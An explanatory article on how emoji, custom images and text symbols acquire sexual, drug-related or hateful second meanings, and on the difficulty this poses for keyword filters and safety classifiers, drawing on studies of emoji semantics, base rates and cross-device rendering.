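# Can safety classifiers read emoji, symbols and visual innuendo?

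## What emoji are and what a safety classifier does

Emoji are the small colour pictures that people put into messages and posts: faces, food, animals, flags. Many of them have picked up a second meaning that the picture doesn't state, and some of those meanings are sexual, hateful or illicit. Users post far more than human moderators can read, so platforms rely on software to find the material they don't allow. That software has to cope with messages like this one:

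"She just sent me a 🍑 last night."

*EMODIS* (Huang, Yu and Yi, 2026) uses this sentence to introduce a test of how well language models understand emoji. The peach may mean the fruit, but it is also slang for buttocks and, more loosely, a sexual hint. A reader will take it as fruit if the earlier conversation was about summer fruit, and as sexual if the two people were flirting. Huang and colleagues wrote 1,000 items of this kind, and three annotators reviewed each one to make sure that the emoji was ambiguous by itself and that nobody could answer the question without the context. Even a very capable system that receives only the sentence therefore has to guess, because it lacks the context.

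### An emoji is a number

When someone types the peach emoji on a phone, the phone sends a number, U+1F351, rather than a picture. The number comes from Unicode, the standard that assigns a number, called a code point, to every character computers exchange, including letters and digits. ("U+" marks it as a Unicode number, and the rest is in base 16.) The receiving device looks up the code point in its own font and draws the peach it finds there. The font or software that does the drawing is called the renderer. Manufacturers draw their own versions of emoji, so the sender and recipient may see somewhat different pictures.

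According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Emoji* (2025), the technical standard for these characters, emoji became available on Japanese mobile phones in 1999, and each phone company developed its own set with its own codes. Emoji sent between customers of different companies could be corrupted or lost. The consortium agreed in 2007 to give emoji standard code points. In 2010 it added 608 emoji, including the peach, which completed a common set of 722 from the Japanese companies.

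Each code point has an official name. The Unicode Consortium's chart *Miscellaneous Symbols and Pictographs* (2025) lists U+1F351 as PEACH and U+1F346 as AUBERGINE, both under "Fruit and vegetable symbols". A note gives "eggplant" as another name for the aubergine. Neither entry includes a sexual meaning, although the chart does record acquired meanings for some symbols. According to its note, the national park symbol has come to suggest saving trees, and people use it to ask others not to print something.

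Another reason official names are a poor guide to meaning is that the Unicode Consortium never changes an assigned formal name, even when practice changes. U+1F473 is still formally MAN WITH TURBAN, although its everyday short name, which the consortium can revise, is now "person wearing turban". The formal name doesn't determine the picture either, and the shapes in the printed charts are only examples. The consortium asks designers to keep a recognisable core shape. Its example is the honey pot, which stands for a picture of a pot of honey and not for an idea such as "sweet".

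An emoji's code point specifies roughly what it looks like, but the people who use it decide what it means. The Unicode Consortium counts this among the attractions of emoji, saying they add "useful ambiguity" to messages. The same ambiguity makes moderation difficult, because a platform can identify exactly which symbol it has received but may have no way to tell what the sender meant by it.

Some emoji consist of several code points, which complicates searching for them by number. The black cat is encoded as the ordinary cat, an invisible joining character and a black square, so a phone with no picture of a black cat shows a cat followed by a square. Skin tones and national flags also use combinations. Version 18.0 of the standard, which the Unicode Consortium (2026) released in September 2026, added nine emoji characters, but the number of emoji on keyboards grows faster because of the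 combinations. Emojipedia's *What's New On World Emoji Day 2026* (2026) put the expected total with this version at 3,972. All of them can be built from fewer than 1,500 separate characters.

### Custom emoji, stickers and text symbols

Many things that look like emoji on screen have no code point. Discord, a chat service where communities run their own "servers", supports both standard and custom emoji. In its developer documentation, *Emoji Resource*, the record for a standard emoji has an empty ID field and the character itself in the name field. A custom emoji is an uploaded image file of up to 256 KiB. It has an ID number and a name, such as "LUL", which the uploader chooses and people with the right permission can change later. The name doesn't have to match the picture, so a user could upload a sexual drawing and name it "lunch", and a moderation system that works only on text would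 receive only the name.

Apple's Genmoji are emoji-like images that users make for themselves. Hurley (2024), in *Bring expression to your app with Genmoji*, a talk for app developers, explains that ordinary emoji are sent as plain text, whereas Genmoji are bitmaps that no Unicode character can describe. Each Genmoji carries a short written description, mainly for accessibility, and Hurley suggests that apps unable to display the image show the description instead. A text-based moderation system can read that description but not the image itself.

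Stickers are images too, usually larger ones that people send in a chat. The Unicode Consortium's longer-term goal is for software to support embedded images as well as emoji characters, so that people can use any symbol they like without waiting for a new code point. If that happens, lists of code points will cover a shrinking share of what users think of as emoji.

Other symbols are plain text. The wink ;-) is an emoticon, a row of punctuation marks that resembles a face, and people can give a coded meaning to a number or a pair of brackets as easily as to a fruit emoji. These ordinary Unicode characters also appear in prices, dates and footnotes, so they are much harder to ban than the aubergine emoji. The boundary between text symbols and emoji is also a little blurred. Some chat programs automatically turn ;-) into 😉, and the digit 8 followed by two further code points becomes the keycap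 emoji 8️⃣.

### What goes in and what comes out

A safety classifier is a model that scores a piece of content for some type of harm. On a scale from 0 to 1, a post might get 0.83 for sexual content and 0.02 for hate. The people who build the system decide what counts as a piece of content. It may be one message, the message with its attached picture, or the last twenty messages and the age listed on the account. That choice can determine whether the classifier scores the peach sentence correctly, because the evidence is in the earlier conversation.

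Somebody has to set a threshold, the score above which the system acts. A platform might delete posts that score over 0.95 and send those between 0.7 and 0.95 to a human reviewer. An AI company can score a user's request before its chatbot answers, and then score the answer. The model ranks a post that scores 0.83 as more likely to break the rules than one that scores 0.6, but 0.83 doesn't necessarily mean an 83% chance. Developers have to check the scores against real outcomes to know whether it does.

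Four kinds of system do this work, often side by side.

A keyword filter compares each post with a list of forbidden words or code points and flags every match. This makes it a blanket rule, one that acts on a symbol wherever it appears. If U+1F351 (the peach emoji) is on the list, the filter flags a fruit seller's posts that use it along with everyone else's.

A trained text classifier learns from posts that people have labelled as acceptable or not, then scores new ones. One such classifier, Perspective API from Google's Jigsaw unit, was widely used when Kirk (2021) discussed the weaknesses of these systems in *Tackling online hate speech one emoji at a time*. Kirk points out that language models process emoji as characters, not pictures. A person who doesn't know the slang can look at a peach emoji and guess what it means. A text classifier instead receives a code point, which its software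 splits or converts into tokens, and has to learn from examples what that code point tends to appear alongside.

A language-model moderator is a large language model, like those behind chatbots, that takes a written policy and a post as input and outputs whether the post breaks the policy. Its operators can change the rules by rewriting the policy, without collecting thousands of new labels.

An image classifier scores the pixels of a picture. It can process a photograph, a sticker or a custom emoji, but it sees a Unicode peach emoji from a text message only if someone posts a screenshot. Vision-language models accept images and text together, so they can classify both.

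### Counting the mistakes

All of these systems make two kinds of error. A false positive is an acceptable post that the system flags, and a false negative is a violating post that it misses. The following example uses invented numbers to show the tradeoff between them.

Suppose a platform bans sexual messages, and 1,000 of its posts contain a peach emoji. Careful human readers who can see the full conversations find that 50 of the posts break the rule. The base rate for the peach on this platform is therefore 50 in 1,000, or 5%. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 flags 80 of the 1,000 posts, and 40 of those are violations. Precision, the share of flagged posts that are violations, is 40 out of 80, or 50%. Recall, the share of violating posts that the classifier flags, is 40 out of 50, or 80%.

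Raising the threshold to 0.9 makes the system more cautious. Putting the peach on a blanket list does the reverse.

| Setting | Posts flagged | Correct flags | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.9 | 25 | 20 | 5 | 30 | 80% | 40% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 50% | 80% |
| Blanket rule | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 0 | 5% | 100% |

Like any rule that flags every use of a symbol, the blanket rule has perfect recall, and its precision equals the base rate. Such a rule does little damage when nearly every use of the symbol is a violation, but when few are, it mostly flags innocent people's posts. Plain accuracy is misleading here, because a system that never flags anything would classify 950 of the 1,000 posts correctly while catching no violations.

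The base rate also affects a classifier's precision, even if the classifier stays the same. At the 0.5 threshold, the imaginary one catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags about 4% of acceptable posts. If it made errors at the same rates on a gardening forum where only 5 of 1,000 peach posts are sexual, it would catch 4 of the 5 and wrongly flag about 42 others, so its precision would drop to about 9%. On a server where half the peach posts break the rule, its precision would be about 95%. A published precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what mix of posts the testers used.

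The count also depends on treating a sexual meaning as a violation, which it often isn't. The rules of a dating app for adults may allow the peach message in either sense, while those of a service for schoolchildren will forbid the sexual one. Working out what the sender meant is a separate step from deciding whether the rules allow it, so a system can interpret a message correctly and still make the wrong decision.

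Anyone who runs a safety classifier therefore needs to know whether it can work out a symbol's intended meaning from the post and any other context it receives. They also need to decide whether the classifier should treat symbols it can't interpret as suspect or let them pass. Treating a harmless symbol as suspect and letting a harmful one pass affect different people, and the two mistakes are rarely equally harmful.

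## How an emoji comes to carry a sexual or coded meaning

Words usually change meaning too slowly to observe. Emoji are easier to follow because each one has a known release date and people post them publicly in huge numbers. The peach emoji reached most users outside Japan in late 2011, and five years later hardly anyone on Twitter was using it to mean the fruit.

How a symbol acquired its second meaning affects how hard that meaning is to detect. Someone who doesn't know the eggplant emoji's sexual meaning can probably guess it from the shape when the emoji appears in a flirtatious message, but nothing about a cupcake emoji suggests that the writer means a vaccine.

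### Where second meanings come from

People use the eggplant for a penis because it looks like one. In *Emojis as Pictures*, the philosopher Emar Maier (2023) calls this an image metaphor, a term from the linguist George Lakoff. When a poet calls a woman's waist an hourglass, the comparison is only about shape. The peach stands for buttocks because of the crease down its middle. The droplets are even more flexible, since a picture of drops doesn't specify the liquid.

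Maier claims more broadly that most emoji are little pictures rather than words. On this account, a picture conveys only that something looks a certain way from some viewpoint, and a heavily simplified picture fits many different scenes. The reader uses context to decide which scene the sender means, or whether a non-literal meaning would fit better. Maier argues that if the eggplant emoji were just another way of writing "eggplant", people would use the word to mean a penis about as readily as they use the emoji. People do occasionally use the word this way, but much less often, and Maier suspects that many of them are copying the emoji. This explanation is plausible, but a fashion that happened to start on phone keyboards would also make the sexual meaning more common for the emoji than for the word.

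Other meanings depend on a symbol's name. On 24 September 2019, when Nancy Pelosi announced an impeachment inquiry into President Trump, the singer Lizzo spelled "impeachment" as "im🍑ment". She usually posted the peach to mean buttocks, according to Emojipedia's *Emoji Spelling Is Peachy🍑*. The pun depends on the English word "peach", so someone who knows the fruit only by its name in another language would not understand it.

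An emoji can also stand for something people associate with what it depicts. Maier's example is the half avocado, which people use for vegan food in general and even for the hipsters who supposedly eat it. Events can create such an association for part of the year. Robertson, Liza and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Journeys*, studied six years of tweets and found that around the start of each NBA season, people used the basketball emoji in much the same contexts as "NBA" and the names of its teams and players. At other times they used it more like "volleyball" and "soccer".

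People who expect a platform to remove a word may replace it with a symbol unrelated to the subject. Anti-vaccine groups on Facebook wrote that someone had "eaten the cake" to mean that the person had taken a vaccine, according to Popular Science's *AI moderators can't keep up with vaccine disinformation's newest language*, which draws on a Bloomberg report. They called doses "slices" and added emoji of pizza, cupcakes and fruit. Almost any food would do, so if a platform blocked the pizza emoji, the groups could switch to another food.

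### How a meaning becomes conventional

The first people to receive an eggplant emoji as a sexual remark had to infer what it meant. The sender evidently wasn't talking about food, the eggplant is shaped like a penis, and the rest of the conversation made a sexual meaning likely. Someone who has seen the emoji used this way many times can remember what it means, as they would with a word. Linguists call this kind of meaning conventional.

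The first experiment in *The Lexicon of Emoji?* (2023) measured how much people agreed about what each emoji meant. In the second, participants judged whether a word and an emoji matched. They were faster and more accurate when agreement about the emoji was higher, even without a sentence for context. The study concludes that people store some emoji in long-term memory much as they store words, and that some emoji have more settled meanings than others. This limits what Maier's account can explain on its own, because a reader who remembers an emoji's meaning doesn't need to interpret the picture each time.

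Familiarity also affects how quickly people read an emoji. Lu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The lexicalization of emojis*, tracked the eye movements of 98 Chinese university students as they read short sentences such as "That ring is very delicate", some with an emoji in place of the noun. Readers looked at common emojis for an average of 408 milliseconds and rare ones for 594, compared with about 355 to 360 for ordinary words in the same position.

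Lu and colleagues found that people read familiar pictures faster, but they chose emoji with one clear, literal meaning, so they didn't directly test second meanings such as the eggplant's. Repetition probably helps people read those faster too. It should also help a text classifier, because the training data will contain many examples of a usage that thousands of people have repeated for years, but none of one that a small group invented last week.

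*Emoji semantics/pragmatics* (Weissman, 2022) discusses the general theory that a speaker who only implies something can say that the listener misunderstood. Someone who sends an ambiguous fruit emoji, for example, can claim to have meant the fruit. This excuse becomes less believable as more people learn the emoji's sexual meaning, so anyone who relies on it has a reason to switch to a symbol whose sexual meaning is less widely known.

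### The eggplant and the peach

The eggplant and the peach joined the Unicode standard in 2010, but emoji only became widely available outside Japan in October 2011, when Apple released iOS 5 for the iPhone, as Robertson and colleagues note. By April 2015, people used the eggplant sexually so often that Instagram excluded it from its new emoji search, according to Know Your Meme's *Eggplant Emoji*. The eggplant had thus gained a well-known sexual meaning less than four years after emoji became widely available.

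Dictionary.com's *Emoji dictionary* quotes posts from 2016. In June a Twitter user asked whether anyone had ever used the eggplant for anything other than a penis. In September the condom maker Durex announced an eggplant-flavoured range, which made sense as publicity only if a general audience already understood the reference. Quotations like these are good evidence that a meaning exists and roughly when people knew it. They can't show what share of eggplant emojis were sexual, because nobody collects examples of the emoji being used for food.

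Emojipedia's *How We Really Use The Peach* counted the ways people used the peach emoji in a sample of tweets. In November 2016, Apple had appeared ready to redraw the emoji to look more like a fruit, but backed down after complaints. On 11 December, Emojipedia collected 1,618 English-language tweets containing the peach over 12 hours. Removing retweets left 571, and staff sorted a random 100 of these by hand.

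| Use of the peach | Share of the 100 tweets | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Buttocks, literal or figurative | 33% | "Finals are about to kick my 🍑" |
| Sexual or suggestive | 27% | Often promotional posts seeking followers |
| Fitness | 13% | Squats |
| The fruit, its flavour or its colour | 7% | Salted caramel peach jam |
| Feeling "peachy" or generally positive | 4% | A shy thank-you |
| No clear meaning | 16% | A peach added to unrelated text |

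Only one of the 100 tweets was about an actual piece of fruit. Emojipedia's headline figure is that up to 93% had nothing to do with peaches, but a moderator needs to know how many broke a rule. Complaining about finals or tweeting about squats doesn't break a rule against sexual content. If all 27 suggestive tweets broke such a rule and none of the others did, a filter that removed every tweet with a peach emoji would have wrongly removed 73 of the 100.

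The figures are also rough. With a sample of 100, the true share of suggestive tweets that day could easily have been anywhere from about 19% to 36%. The sample covers half a day of public posts, and Emojipedia points out that it does not cover private messages. Refinery29's *It's Official* (2016) gave the same percentages as if they came from all 571 tweets. Automated posts can also distort the results. Eight of the ten emoji that most often appeared alongside the peach were other fruits and vegetables, mostly because of a single flower-selling bot, so software that used only co-occurrence might have classified the peach as mainly a food emoji.

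Surveys give some idea of how people use emoji in private. UBC Okanagan's *UBC study examines use of emojis in romantic contexts* reports that researchers at the Canadian university asked more than 650 people about emoji and sexual messages. The participants' top sexually suggestive emoji were the smirking, winking and kissing faces, the sweat droplets and the eggplant. The magazine Chatelaine reported that the peach was much less popular than the eggplant. The lead researcher, Jocelyn Wentland, told the magazine that there is a "specific sexy dictionary" of emoji that people "just seem to know".

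The list is hard to build a filter from because three of its five entries are faces. People also send winks with jokes and kisses to their grandmothers, so a platform could hardly treat those messages as suspect.

### Tracking meanings month by month

A hand count describes only one moment, so Robertson and colleagues used word vectors to follow hundreds of emoji over several years. They took the vectors from an earlier study of Twitter posts, which had a separate set for each month from January 2012. A word vector is a list of numbers that summarises the contexts in which a word or emoji appears, so words or emoji that people use in similar sentences have similar vectors. The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

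The researchers then measured how each emoji's use had changed:

1. They took the first month with a vector for the emoji as its "anchor", the starting point for all later comparisons.
2. They found the 25 words whose vectors were closest to the emoji's, leaving out hashtags and other emoji.
3. They recorded how similar the emoji was to those words in the anchor month and in the later month. This gave them two lists of up to 25 numbers, since a word had to occur in both months to count.
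4. They calculated the cosine similarity between the two lists. The lower it was, the more the emoji's use had changed.

As an invented example with only three neighbouring words, suppose the skull's similarity to "zombie", "corpse" and "lmao" (laughing my ass off) was 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1 in 2012, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 in 2014. The cosine similarity between the two lists is about 0.43, which indicates a large change. If the 2014 figures had been 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, it would have been above 0.99.

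Robertson and colleagues applied the method to 348 emoji, with data going back to 2012, and used software to group those that changed in similar ways. They chose five groups because the patterns looked distinct, so the exact boundaries are partly a matter of judgment. The largest group, with 247 emoji, changed slowly and stayed fairly stable. Another 47 had a sudden, extreme change that later faded, and nine had a milder, more gradual version of it. Fifteen hardly changed until near the end of the period. The remaining 30 had been moving away from their original use since the start, apparently at an increasing rate. When the researchers ranked all 348 by how much their scores varied, only the top four showed large, lasting changes.

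An emoji in the large, mostly stable group hasn't necessarily kept its literal meaning. The skull emoji is in that group, yet its closest words changed from "zombie" and "corpse" in 2012 to "lmao" and similar terms in 2014, as people went from using it mainly for death to using it for dying of laughter. The method also measures change since the first month, not distance from the official name, so an emoji that already had a sexual meaning in its first month and kept it would count as stable.

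The researchers expected emoji for abstract things to change most, but reported that emoji for concrete things did. They suggest that a picture of a concrete object can acquire a meaning through its shape. This fits the eggplant well, but their statistical test supports it only weakly. They could find concreteness ratings for only 16 of the 53 emoji that changed most. These averaged 4.59, where 5 is the most concrete, against 3.04 for a general list of English words. Most emoji are pictures of concrete things, so 16 chosen at random would probably also average higher than a list that includes words like "justice". A comparison with the emoji that didn't change would be more useful.

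Their data end in 2018. Zhou, Lu and Ai (2024), in *From Adoption to Adaption*, studied newer emoji in English tweets from May 2018 to May 2022. For most of the five most popular emoji released in 2018, the average sentiment of tweets containing them stayed about level over the first year, but tweets with the pleading face became steadily more positive. In October 2018 the words most closely associated with it included "sad" and "sorry", and a year later they included "precious" and "cutest". Zhou and colleagues also found "token" among the words most closely associated with the coin emoji in spring 2022, a sign that people were using it for cryptocurrency.

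Sentiment scores are a crude way to look for coded meanings. People could start using a fruit emoji to flirt without changing its score, because posts about fruit and flirtatious posts both tend to be cheerful.

### Drugs, hate and vaccines

The maple leaf is one of the 15 emoji that hardly changed in the study by Robertson and colleagues, but it has a well-documented second meaning. From August to November, the words closest to it were words like "autumn" and "chilly". From December to July they were "weed", "smoke", "blunt" and "stoner", because the leaf looks a bit like a cannabis leaf. Averaging over the whole year hides this seasonal shift. How often the maple leaf refers to cannabis also depends on the season, so a threshold that a platform tuned on October's posts might work badly in March.

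This is evidence about people talking about cannabis, not selling it. Any user might post "stoner" or "blunt", and none of the closest words that Robertson and colleagues list refers to a price or a delivery. Sellers have an obvious reason to use a symbol their customers already know, but the leaf doesn't give a moderator the sign of a sale needed to find them.

The frog emoji shows that a harmless symbol can quickly become associated with abuse, and that the association can fade. In 2012 and 2013 its closest words included "lizard" and "bunny". In 2014 they were "kermit" and "snitch", from a joke in which Kermit the Frog makes a catty remark and adds "but that's none of my business". From 2015 they included a racial slur, "hate" and "pepe", the name of a cartoon frog that the far right adopted. By 2017 people were starting to use the emoji for the Kermit joke again, and also as a symbol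 for gossip. Robertson and colleagues point out that searches for Pepe and Trump peaked after the frog's use had already changed, which suggests that the 2016 US election didn't cause the change.

Word vectors combine everyone's posts, so they can't show how a particular group uses a code. For VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025), Francesca Gentile and Isabella Gomez O'Keefe instead read comments on a single TikTok video by hand. The video, the Daily Mail's clip of Elon Musk's speech at President Trump's inauguration, had about 131,000 comments by late January 2025. Some commenters used a taco emoji for Hispanic people and a gorilla or watermelon emoji for Black people. These codes draw on old racist stereotypes, so human readers can easily recognize them. They are difficult for software because most people who post a taco emoji are talking about food.

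According to Gentile and O'Keefe, such codes help users avoid moderation and also make them feel part of a group that is in the know. If that's right, people would keep using them even on a platform with no moderation, and better detection wouldn't remove the incentive. But one video chosen for its popularity can't show how common the codes are on TikTok, and a comment can't show whether its writer is a committed extremist or a teenager trying to shock people.

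Sources differ on how much harm coded posts do. According to Popular Science, codes circulate mostly among people who already know them, so they aren't a major tool for recruitment. Gentile and O'Keefe found commenters under a video with 70 million views explaining to others how to use the codes correctly, which suggests that outsiders can learn them there. The two accounts concern different groups and platforms, and neither measured how many people changed their views.

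Meta, which owns Facebook, told Popular Science that attempts to avoid detection were a sign that it was enforcing its COVID misinformation rules effectively. This has some merit, since people have less need to write "cake" if "vaccine" gets past moderation. But the attempts don't show how many of the "cake" posts Facebook caught.

### Lists of secret meanings

Websites, newspapers and safety campaigns publish lists of "secret" emoji meanings, many of them for worried parents. The quality of the evidence varies widely, often within one list. For example, a glossary on the food website Food24 says that a blueberry means single, cherries mean in a relationship and a raspberry means unwilling to commit. It credits teenage girls on Snapchat with inventing the code and cites "word on the emoji street" as evidence that the trend was already declining. It also says that a slice of pizza can mean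 "I love you" and guesses that this is because everyone loves pizza. The same glossary correctly gives buttocks as the main meaning of the peach, but nothing on the page would help a parent tell that well-supported entry from a guess.

An entry in Dictionary.com's emoji dictionary is better evidence because it quotes real posts, with names and dates that a reader can check. But editors chose the examples, so a rare usage can look as important as a common one. Surveys and hand counts are a better guide to how common a meaning is, if the people or posts sampled resemble those the reader cares about.

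Even a correct entry may not help much with a particular message. Depending on the list, a pineapple can mean cannabis, a complicated relationship or an interest in swinging, but the sender may just be on holiday. A list can establish that some people use the pineapple in one of these ways, but not how often the emoji carries that meaning, which a parent or platform would need to know to judge how worrying a lone pineapple is. A company that copied such a list into a keyword filter would get the errors of a blanket rule and any meanings the list's author had made up.

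People who exploit children can also use coded symbols to conceal what they are doing. This is where people are most tempted to rely on a list of known codes, and where missing one can do the most damage. In *Talking in codes*, Mgqoboka (2026) argues that protecting children can't depend solely on whether an adult or an algorithm recognises what an emoji means. Mgqoboka notes that existing protections for children's rights already address the harm people do through digital media rather than the emoji themselves.

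## Why the same emoji reads differently across communities and devices

A list of emoji meanings is also limited because people don't all read an emoji the same way. A teenager and a grandparent can interpret the same thumbs up differently, and a couple may use an octopus to mean something nobody else could guess. Two phones may also show different pictures for the same emoji. A platform therefore has to know whose reading counts as correct before it can judge whether a classifier got a message right.

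### Age, gender and language

Zhukova and Herring (2024), in *Benign or Toxic?*, studied how people read messages that might be threats. They took two sentences, "Meet me at the park at 6pm" and "You're going to regret that", and made a friendlier and a ruder version of each by adding words such as "Great!" or "fool". They then paired each of the six resulting sentences with four emoji (a smiling face, a thumbs up, a fire and a bomb), one at a time, to make 24 messages. Each of 273 adults in the United States rated six of these messages for how friendly, playful, sarcastic, passive-aggressive, offensive and threatening they seemed.

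The older the respondents were, the less friendly they found messages with the fire emoji, and the friendlier they found those with the thumbs up. Baby Boomers, born between 1946 and 1964, also rated the fire messages as more offensive and more threatening than younger people did. Many younger people use the fire as praise, and one Millennial complained that it "usually means something really good", so it didn't fit the text. Gen Z, the youngest group, rated messages with the smiling face as more passive-aggressive than Millennials did.

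It's unclear how big these gaps are, because Zhukova and Herring report p-values (how surprising a difference would be if the groups really agreed) but not how many points apart the groups were. With six scales, four emoji and four generations to compare, a few differences could pass the usual 5% test by chance. The sample was also recruited through social media and university mailing lists, and included only 38 Baby Boomers. The trends for the fire and the thumbs up are believable because they run steadily from one generation to the next, but they're too rough for a platform to set a different threshold for each age group.

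The evidence on gender is thinner. Women and men didn't differ overall, but the 33 non-binary respondents found the messages more sarcastic than women did. According to the paper's abstract, they also found the messages more passive-aggressive and threatening, but those two differences weren't statistically significant. *Gender and Age Influences on Interpretation of Emoji Functions* (Herring and Dainas, 2020) surveyed 519 people about what function emoji served in Facebook comments. Similarly, women and men gave broadly similar answers, while the 48 respondents who described their gender as "other" differed. *Exploring Gender Differences in Emoji Usage* (Lin, 2025) looked at senders instead, and found that women used more intense anger emoji towards men than towards women, while men showed no such pattern.

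The words around the emoji also mattered a great deal. Respondents found "You're going to regret that" more threatening than the park sentence, and any message seemed more threatening when they imagined a stranger sending it. They mostly read the park sentence as friendly and playful whichever emoji followed it, including the bomb. This is evidence against treating every bomb emoji as a threat, but a real case shows why nobody can ignore the emoji. Zhukova and Herring based the park sentence on an Instagram post by a 12-year-old girl in Virginia, who wrote "meet me in the library Tuesday" followed by gun, knife and bomb emoji. The authorities charged her with threatening her school.

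Even the sender's age can change how people read an emoji. Zhukova and Herring describe an experiment by Cui (2022) with Chinese speakers, in which younger participants were more likely to find a smile sarcastic or mean if a young person had sent it. Older participants tended to take it as positive whoever the sender was. A classifier that receives only the text does not have the sender's or the reader's age.

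Emoji meanings seem to differ less between languages than one might expect. In *How cosmopolitan are emojis?*, Barbieri, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) compared the contexts in which people used emoji in several languages. The overall meaning of the emoji they studied carried over from one language to another, although people interpreted some of them differently. For *Semantics and Sentiment* (2024), researchers asked speakers of English, Portuguese and Chinese whether emoji in context were literal or figurative. People disagreed much more about some emoji than others, but the level of disagreement for each emoji was fairly consistent across languages, which suggests that much of the ambiguity comes from the picture itself.

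These findings are somewhat reassuring for a company that wants to use one classifier in several countries. But such broad comparisons would miss a drug code used only by teenagers in one town.

### Meanings that two people share

An emoji can have a meaning that only two people share. Wiseman and Gould (2018), in *Repurposing Emoji for Personalised Communication*, asked people online whether they used an emoji with a meaning that a third party wouldn't understand. Of the 134 who answered, 57 said no. The researchers discarded five other responses, mostly because the meanings were already widely known, and analysed the remaining 72.

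Nearly half of the 72 people used their emoji with a partner, and 85% used it with just one other person. The most common purpose was affection (21%), followed by standing for a particular person or animal (19%). One participant used a pig's face for a local pub called The Three Piggies. Another used the bath emoji for a coffin because it was the closest thing a friend could find. Four people reported using the octopus, and one of them had picked it because it seemed random.

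One participant in Wiseman and Gould's study used a slice of pizza to mean "I love you", explaining that the couple loved each other as much as they loved pizza. The Food24 glossary presents the same meaning as general slang. Perhaps other couples do use it, but the example shows how a couple's private meaning could end up in a general glossary.

A small share of the private meanings would be relevant to a moderator. About 7% concerned sex, and 6% of participants said they used an emoji to be discreet about sex or illegal activity. One didn't want to type the names of drugs in insecure messages. Another was messaging a partner who was cheating on someone else, and thought little pictures would be harder to use as proof. Each percentage represents four or five people, and people with a private emoji were probably more likely to answer the survey, so the figures are weak evidence of how common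 such codes are in general.

When only two people share an emoji's meaning, a classifier may find evidence of it only in their earlier messages. A rule that treated every unexplained emoji as suspicious would catch an occasional drug deal but would also wrongly flag many pet names.

### One number, several pictures

Readings also vary by device, because each maker draws its own version of an emoji. In *"Blissfully happy" or "ready to fight"*, Miller, Thebault-Spieker and colleagues (2016) measured this effect using 22 popular emoji of faces and people, as drawn by Apple, Google, Microsoft, Samsung and LG. Each of 304 participants in the United States saw 15 of the drawings, without any message, and rated the feeling in each from −5 (strongly negative) to 5 (strongly positive).

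The researchers scored disagreement as the average gap between every pair of ratings. If three people rate a drawing 5, 2 and −1, for example, the gaps are 3, 3 and 6, so the score is 4. To compare two companies' drawings, they paired each rating of one with each rating of the other.

Even when two people looked at the same drawing, they disagreed 25% of the time on whether it was positive, neutral or negative. Microsoft's laughing face with tightly closed eyes had the highest disagreement score, 4.40, with 54% of participants rating it positive and 44% negative. Apple's sleeping face scored only 0.45, since nearly everyone called it neutral.

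The average gap was 1.86 points when two people saw the same company's drawing and 2.03 when they saw different companies' drawings, an increase of only 0.17 points, or about 9%. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even if every company used the same pictures.

A few emoji varied far more than the average, however. U+1F601, then called "grinning face with smiling eyes", looked "blissfully happy" to a participant who saw Google's version and "ready to fight" to one who saw Apple's. On average, ratings of Apple's drawing differed from ratings of each of the other four by more than 4.7 points. Apple has since redrawn it, so the exact scores from 2016 are no longer reliable, but any redesign can create a new mismatch.

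*Understanding Emoji Ambiguity in Context* (Miller, Kluver and colleagues, 2017) tested whether surrounding words reduce disagreement about emoji, since people rarely read emoji alone. Its 2,482 participants rated the ten most ambiguous emoji from the earlier study, either alone or inside real tweets. When people saw the same drawing, context significantly reduced disagreement for only one emoji, the raised hands, whose score fell from 2.24 to 1.76. Disagreement about the relieved face rose from 1.63 to 1.94, and the other eight showed no significant change.

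Context can still help people interpret an emoji. The tweets gave participants little to go on, because they were at most 140 characters long and the researchers had left out any that mentioned another user or contained a hashtag or link. Participants were also judging feeling, and sarcasm can make a smile harder to judge. Whether a peach means fruit or buttocks is often an easier question, and the word "jam" can settle it. For tone, though, people may disagree as much with one short post as they do without it.

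Senders often don't know that their emoji can look different on other devices. In *What I See is What You Don't Get*, Hillberg, Levonian and colleagues (2018) surveyed 710 Twitter users who had recently posted an emoji. When shown their own tweets, 47% said everyone would see them exactly that way. When the researchers displayed the other versions and asked directly, 25% said they hadn't known the emoji could vary. The true share who were unaware probably lies between those figures, since some people knew but hadn't thought of it until the second question.

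After seeing how their tweets looked on other devices, 20% of participants said they would have edited the tweet or not sent it. The figure was 33% among those who hadn't known that emoji look different across devices and 16% among the rest. The question was hypothetical, the participants were mostly young people who had clicked on an advertisement, and some simply found the other drawings ugly. Still, 40% thought that at least some followers saw a version that didn't convey their intended message. A moderator who reads hostility in a face emoji may be reacting to a drawing the sender never saw.

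### The pistol and the water pistol

U+1F52B, which Unicode names PISTOL, is a clear example of an emoji that has looked different across devices. According to Fortune (2018), Microsoft drew it as a toy ray gun from 2013. In August 2016, Apple announced that it would replace its black pistol with a green water gun (MPR News, *Apple ditches pistol emoji in favor of water gun*, 2016). Microsoft switched to a realistic revolver the same year. If an iPhone user then sent a water gun to suggest a water fight, a Windows user could see a revolver.

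Google was still keeping its realistic pistol in November 2016, according to Kokalitcheva's *Here's Why Google Is Keeping Its 'Gun' Emoji Looking Like a Pistol* (2016). By April 2018, Twitter, Samsung and WhatsApp had followed Apple in switching to a water pistol, Google was making the change on Android phones, and Facebook had confirmed that it would do the same. Fortune expected Microsoft to be the only one left with a handgun. According to Emojipedia's *X Redesigns Water Pistol Emoji Back To A Firearm*, the main companies completed the change in 2018.

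The agreement lasted about six years, until X (formerly Twitter) changed its water pistol emoji back into a firearm in July 2024. iPhone in Canada's *X Reverts Water Pistol Emoji Back to Firearm Icon* (2024) explains that the change appeared on the website but not in X on Android phones, which had shown the device's own emoji since February 2023. Someone could therefore post a water pistol from an Android phone that a reader on the website would see as a gun.

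Emoji in old posts change too, because a device redraws them each time it displays the post. A 2015 threat that showed a pistol appears with a water gun on a phone with a newer font. After X changed its pistol emoji, a 2019 joke about a water fight appeared on its website with a firearm. Only a screenshot preserves what someone saw at the time, which matters if a moderator or a court is deciding whether a message was frightening.

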